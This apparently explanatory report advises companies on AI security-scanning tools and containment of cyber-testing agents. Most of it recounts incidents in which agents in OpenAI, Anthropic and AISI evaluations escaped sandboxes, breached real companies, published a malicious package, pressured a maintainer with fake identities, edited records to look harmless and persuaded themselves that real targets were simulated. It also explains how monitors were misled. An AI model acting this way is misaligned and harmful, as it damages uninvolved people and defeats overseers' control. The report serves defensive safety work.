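- A plugin scans a repository, sorts existing security alerts and prepares fixes.
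- A cloud service watches a repository and examines new changes.
- A command-line tool scans many repositories or runs as part of a company's automatic build.

OpenAI now calls its remote scanning and patching service Daybreak Defense Factory, and the local version the Daybreak Plugin. When it can do so safely, the software writes a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. Otherwise, it records what remains unproven. OpenAI reports that the cloud service has analysed more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases. These figures show wide use but don't measure how many real flaws it found.

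The command-line tool's local scans run with the user's own permissions and without asking for approval, so OpenAI advises removing unrelated credentials first. Anyone who can see a proposed change can also see the findings the reviewer posts on it. On a public repository, that could reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

Companies should also compare the product with a general coding agent on their own code, since plain Codex did better in the test by Yang and colleagues. That test measured only detection, so the results don't reflect the value of sorting old alerts or preparing fixes.

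Anthropic describes Cisco's Foundry Security Spec as an open-source release that helps other defenders build an evaluation system similar to Cisco's own. It suits an organisation whose engineers want to design their own harness, but a small team that needs its first scan this month would do better with a finished product.

### Integration work

Kale (2026) warns in *The waitlist is not the control* that a company isn't ready to use these models just because a vendor has admitted it. OpenAI likewise tells customers that approval won't configure their environment. Customers still have to decide which systems and actions are in scope, limit the agent's permissions, isolate its tests and have people review important decisions. The test environment itself has to enforce these limits.

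OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint on the company's own systems that involved more than 250 people and covered over 100 service areas. OpenAI already had the models and the scanning software, but it still had to list its systems, find out who owned them and build environments where agents could reproduce flaws.

Several of these jobs limited the sprint's speed. OpenAI stopped sending findings to teams until it got better at removing duplicates. These made up 37% of findings, close to the 39% in Cloudflare's combined pool. Teams eventually accepted 90.6% of the ownership assignments. At that rate, people would still have to find the right owner for 94 of every 1,000 findings.

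Setting up test environments was another constraint, because missing software or different settings could make a test fail even if the flaw was real. After OpenAI dealt with some of these problems, agents reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software, and the false-positive rate after this testing was 0.81%. Some of the other 80% of findings may have been duplicates or real flaws that the environment couldn't reproduce.

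OpenAI also found that a merged patch had not always reached every running system. It added checks after deployment, but did not let the software reopen tickets automatically because some updates were just slow to arrive. A company that buys a scanner will also need to distinguish merged patches from deployed ones, and only its own deployment records can show which machines are still running the old code.

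## Security tests that reached real outside systems

Verified access relaxes some of a provider's filters, so the customer's own harness becomes the main limit on what an agent can reach. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had attacked people or companies that had no part in the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

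These agents were trying to solve practice challenges, and the testers had turned off the providers' filters to measure the models' full ability. A company testing its own network would set a different task, but it would also give an agent attack tools, a goal and hours to work alone.

### OpenAI: a way out through an approved service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a given piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from an internally hosted OpenAI service that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet themselves. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

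Once online, the agents looked for answers on other companies' platforms. They found exposed credentials for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and used them with other flaws to enter its production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios reports that they also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

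Much of this effort didn't even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the hidden answer but believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents:

- **Late May:** A team saw agents leaving one another messages in the package service and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
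- **5–7 July:** After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI's own alert came three days later.

OpenAI has since quarantined the research model and delayed some training. It is also building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring models' reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub.

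### Anthropic: an internet connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

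All four cases involved challenges built by Irregular, the firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade detection. Claude's task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts described Claude as having no internet access, which was false because of a misconfiguration, and didn't list the systems it was allowed to attack.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How it ended |
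|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by mistake, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outside system, collected credentials and read one person's private information | It ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't get the answer from its intended target, and a real company had nearly the same name | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
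| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a document that suggested attacking through a public software repository | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security vendor's database | The session timed out |

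The repository removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them. By late July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the first three organisations affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### AISI: internet access on purpose

AISI compared two cyber ranges by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but didn't tell them to leave outside systems and people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope.

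In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been overstepping since 25 July. The evaluation had no monitor of its own, and AISI's general security monitoring caught the agents instead.

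The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations before resuming most of the paused evaluations around the start of October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

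### Explaining away the evidence

In July, Anthropic called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It based this largely on what the models wrote as they worked. Mythos 5, for instance, reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

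Anthropic tested that explanation and withdrew it in September. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run without its context, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of it.

The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When they added stronger signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, much as before. It abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload in 22% of replays.

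Anthropic now considers the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. In its own four cases, Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done or to pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

Opus 4.7 instead identified the company as real but wrongly treated it as part of the exercise. Adding a domain registration record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

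The internal research model's decision to stop had seemed encouraging in July, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but it might never stop if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue.

AISI's researchers reached similar conclusions about their own case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In simulated repeats, the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models.

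### Was the harness to blame?

McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. Netragard, a penetration-testing firm, argues in *OpenAI's Australian Medicare Breach* (2026) that the AI in another OpenAI case didn't go rogue, and blames weak security at the victim and a "sloppy harness" at OpenAI.

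Better containment could have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Poor containment is a weaker explanation of AISI's results, because all seven models went through the same evaluation but behaved differently. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. The faulty prompts may have affected some models more than others, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is large.

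Anthropic also found a likely contributing cause in Mythos 5's training. It had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task, and it now considers this a mistake.

An organisation can't retrain a model it buys, but it can choose a different one. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is far too high for a company to rely on the model to avoid harm. As AISI (2026) concluded in October, the test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

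### Agents with no acceptable way to fail

In most of these cases, the agent was stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages during the incident. Two of Anthropic's models had lost their targets.

Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an option to end a broken task without penalty. The model ended the task every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

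Anthropic therefore asks outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge has a solution before they run it. A company testing its own network can't do that, because it doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. Its harness should accept "nothing found within scope" as a valid result and pause the run if the target goes offline.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Each of these failures suggests a safeguard, and most of the safeguards make a test somewhat less like a real attack.

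| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| The network and the prompt both limit targets | Opus 4.7 attacked a company with a similar name | The agent can't follow a route through a supplier |
| The harness blocks outbound connections by default | Agents reached the internet from all three organisations' tests | The agent can't fetch new tools or look up recent flaws |
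| Credentials are narrow and expire quickly | Many OpenAI workloads shared one credential | The test may miss what an intruder could do with an old, powerful password |
| A person approves high-impact actions | An agent in AISI's test contacted real people | The agent works more slowly than an attacker would |
| The harness keeps independent logs and watches them live | Anthropic found its cases months or weeks late | False alarms interrupt legitimate attacks |
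| Staff have practised stopping a run | An OpenAI run continued after an alert | An early stop hides where the attack would have led |
| The owner authorises the test in writing | Opus 4.7 assumed that it had permission | Systems whose owners haven't agreed stay out of the test |

### Enforcing the scope

Anthropic now tells evaluators to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, the model has reason to treat the real internet as part of the simulation.

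A better prompt isn't enough to keep a model within scope during a long run. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of its scope just before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run lasted 1,881 actions, so a limit stated once at the beginning could easily become less effective. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

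The network should therefore refuse connections to anything outside the scope. For the expenses service, a gateway could let the agent reach the staging copy but block connections to the service's payroll supplier. The agent might then miss a real attack route through that supplier, which the company would have to test separately with the supplier's permission.

Anthropic wants evaluations to have no outside connection by default except to the model, with the key for that connection stored where the agent can't reach it. Evaluators should check these settings before every evaluation. They should also first have the model try to break out of its sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

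OpenAI's case shows why any exception needs the same scrutiny. Its package service was supposed to reduce contact with the internet but became the route to it. It would be safer to load the packages in advance onto a read-only server with no internet connection of its own.

An isolated test can still be useful. For example, agents took over AISI's Zero Energy range without internet access. Testing what outsiders can reach from the internet requires a live connection, but the harness can restrict it to the company's own addresses.

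### Credentials, shared storage and approvals

OpenAI's agents used their shared credential to write messages in the package service, and later exploited a flaw to turn that credential into administrator access. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. In AISI's test, an agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

Giving each run its own credentials would limit what one compromised agent can pass on. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. In the expenses example, Ana's and Ben's test accounts could expire when the run ends. The runs also need separate storage, or a shared database like Cloudflare's that the harness controls and records. Otherwise, an agent may follow another agent's instructions while its operators think it is working alone.

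In July, responding to the OpenAI case, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. These could include deleting data, creating an account on an outside service, publishing anything or messaging a person. Mythos 5 would have needed approval long before it published its package, because it first spent hundreds of actions trying to register accounts.

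The approver should see the exact action and destination, not only the agent's account of them, because Mythos 5 would have described its upload as part of a simulation. Approving an action also shouldn't widen the scope, which happened in one session that Yu and colleagues studied.

### Watching a run and stopping it

The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so even an hourly check could have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had ended. It now has live monitors that block escape attempts and unexpected internet access before they take effect, end the task and alert a person. In later tests, these monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the four cases.

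A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistake. One of Anthropic's offline monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's explanations that the targets were simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's case if that model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. Running separate checks with and without the reasoning would be sensible.

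Monitors also need the list of permitted targets, because an authorised attack can look just like an unauthorised one. The classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise. A record of network connections would have shown the unfamiliar addresses.

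The agent must not be able to alter these records. At OpenAI, the secrets agents could read included credentials for a security monitoring tool. Running the harness on a separate machine, as Cochise does, is a simple way to lower this risk.

An alert is useful only if someone has the authority and the means to act on it. OpenAI's staff had both the alert and the explanation on 27 June, but let the run continue. The November guidance tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems. A company could start a harmless run, have the staff on duty stop it, and check that every process has ended and every credential has stopped working. A similar test could have revealed that Anthropic's command for giving up was broken.

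### Written authorisation

Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 at different points in its run whether it had permission to enter the company's system, and 75% of its answers were yes. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the answer was always that the model's actions weren't permitted. A harness therefore shouldn't rely on the model to judge whether access is permitted.

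The authorisation should name the systems and their owners, the accounts and dates, the forbidden actions and a person who can stop the test. A company that rents its servers or relies on a supplier's software may also need the supplier's consent. These details matter even more for an AI agent than for human testers, because an agent can try thousands of addresses before anyone notices that one was missing from the list.

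The November guidance covers environments for testing AI models and agents, including agents intended for cyber defence, but not the production environments where agents operate. It recommends threat modelling of how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. For wider use, the July advice is to start with clearly defined, lower-risk tasks and allow more autonomy only as confidence in the controls grows. A company might start by scanning code, then let an agent attack an isolated staging copy, and consider production only after its staff have shown they can detect and stop a run.
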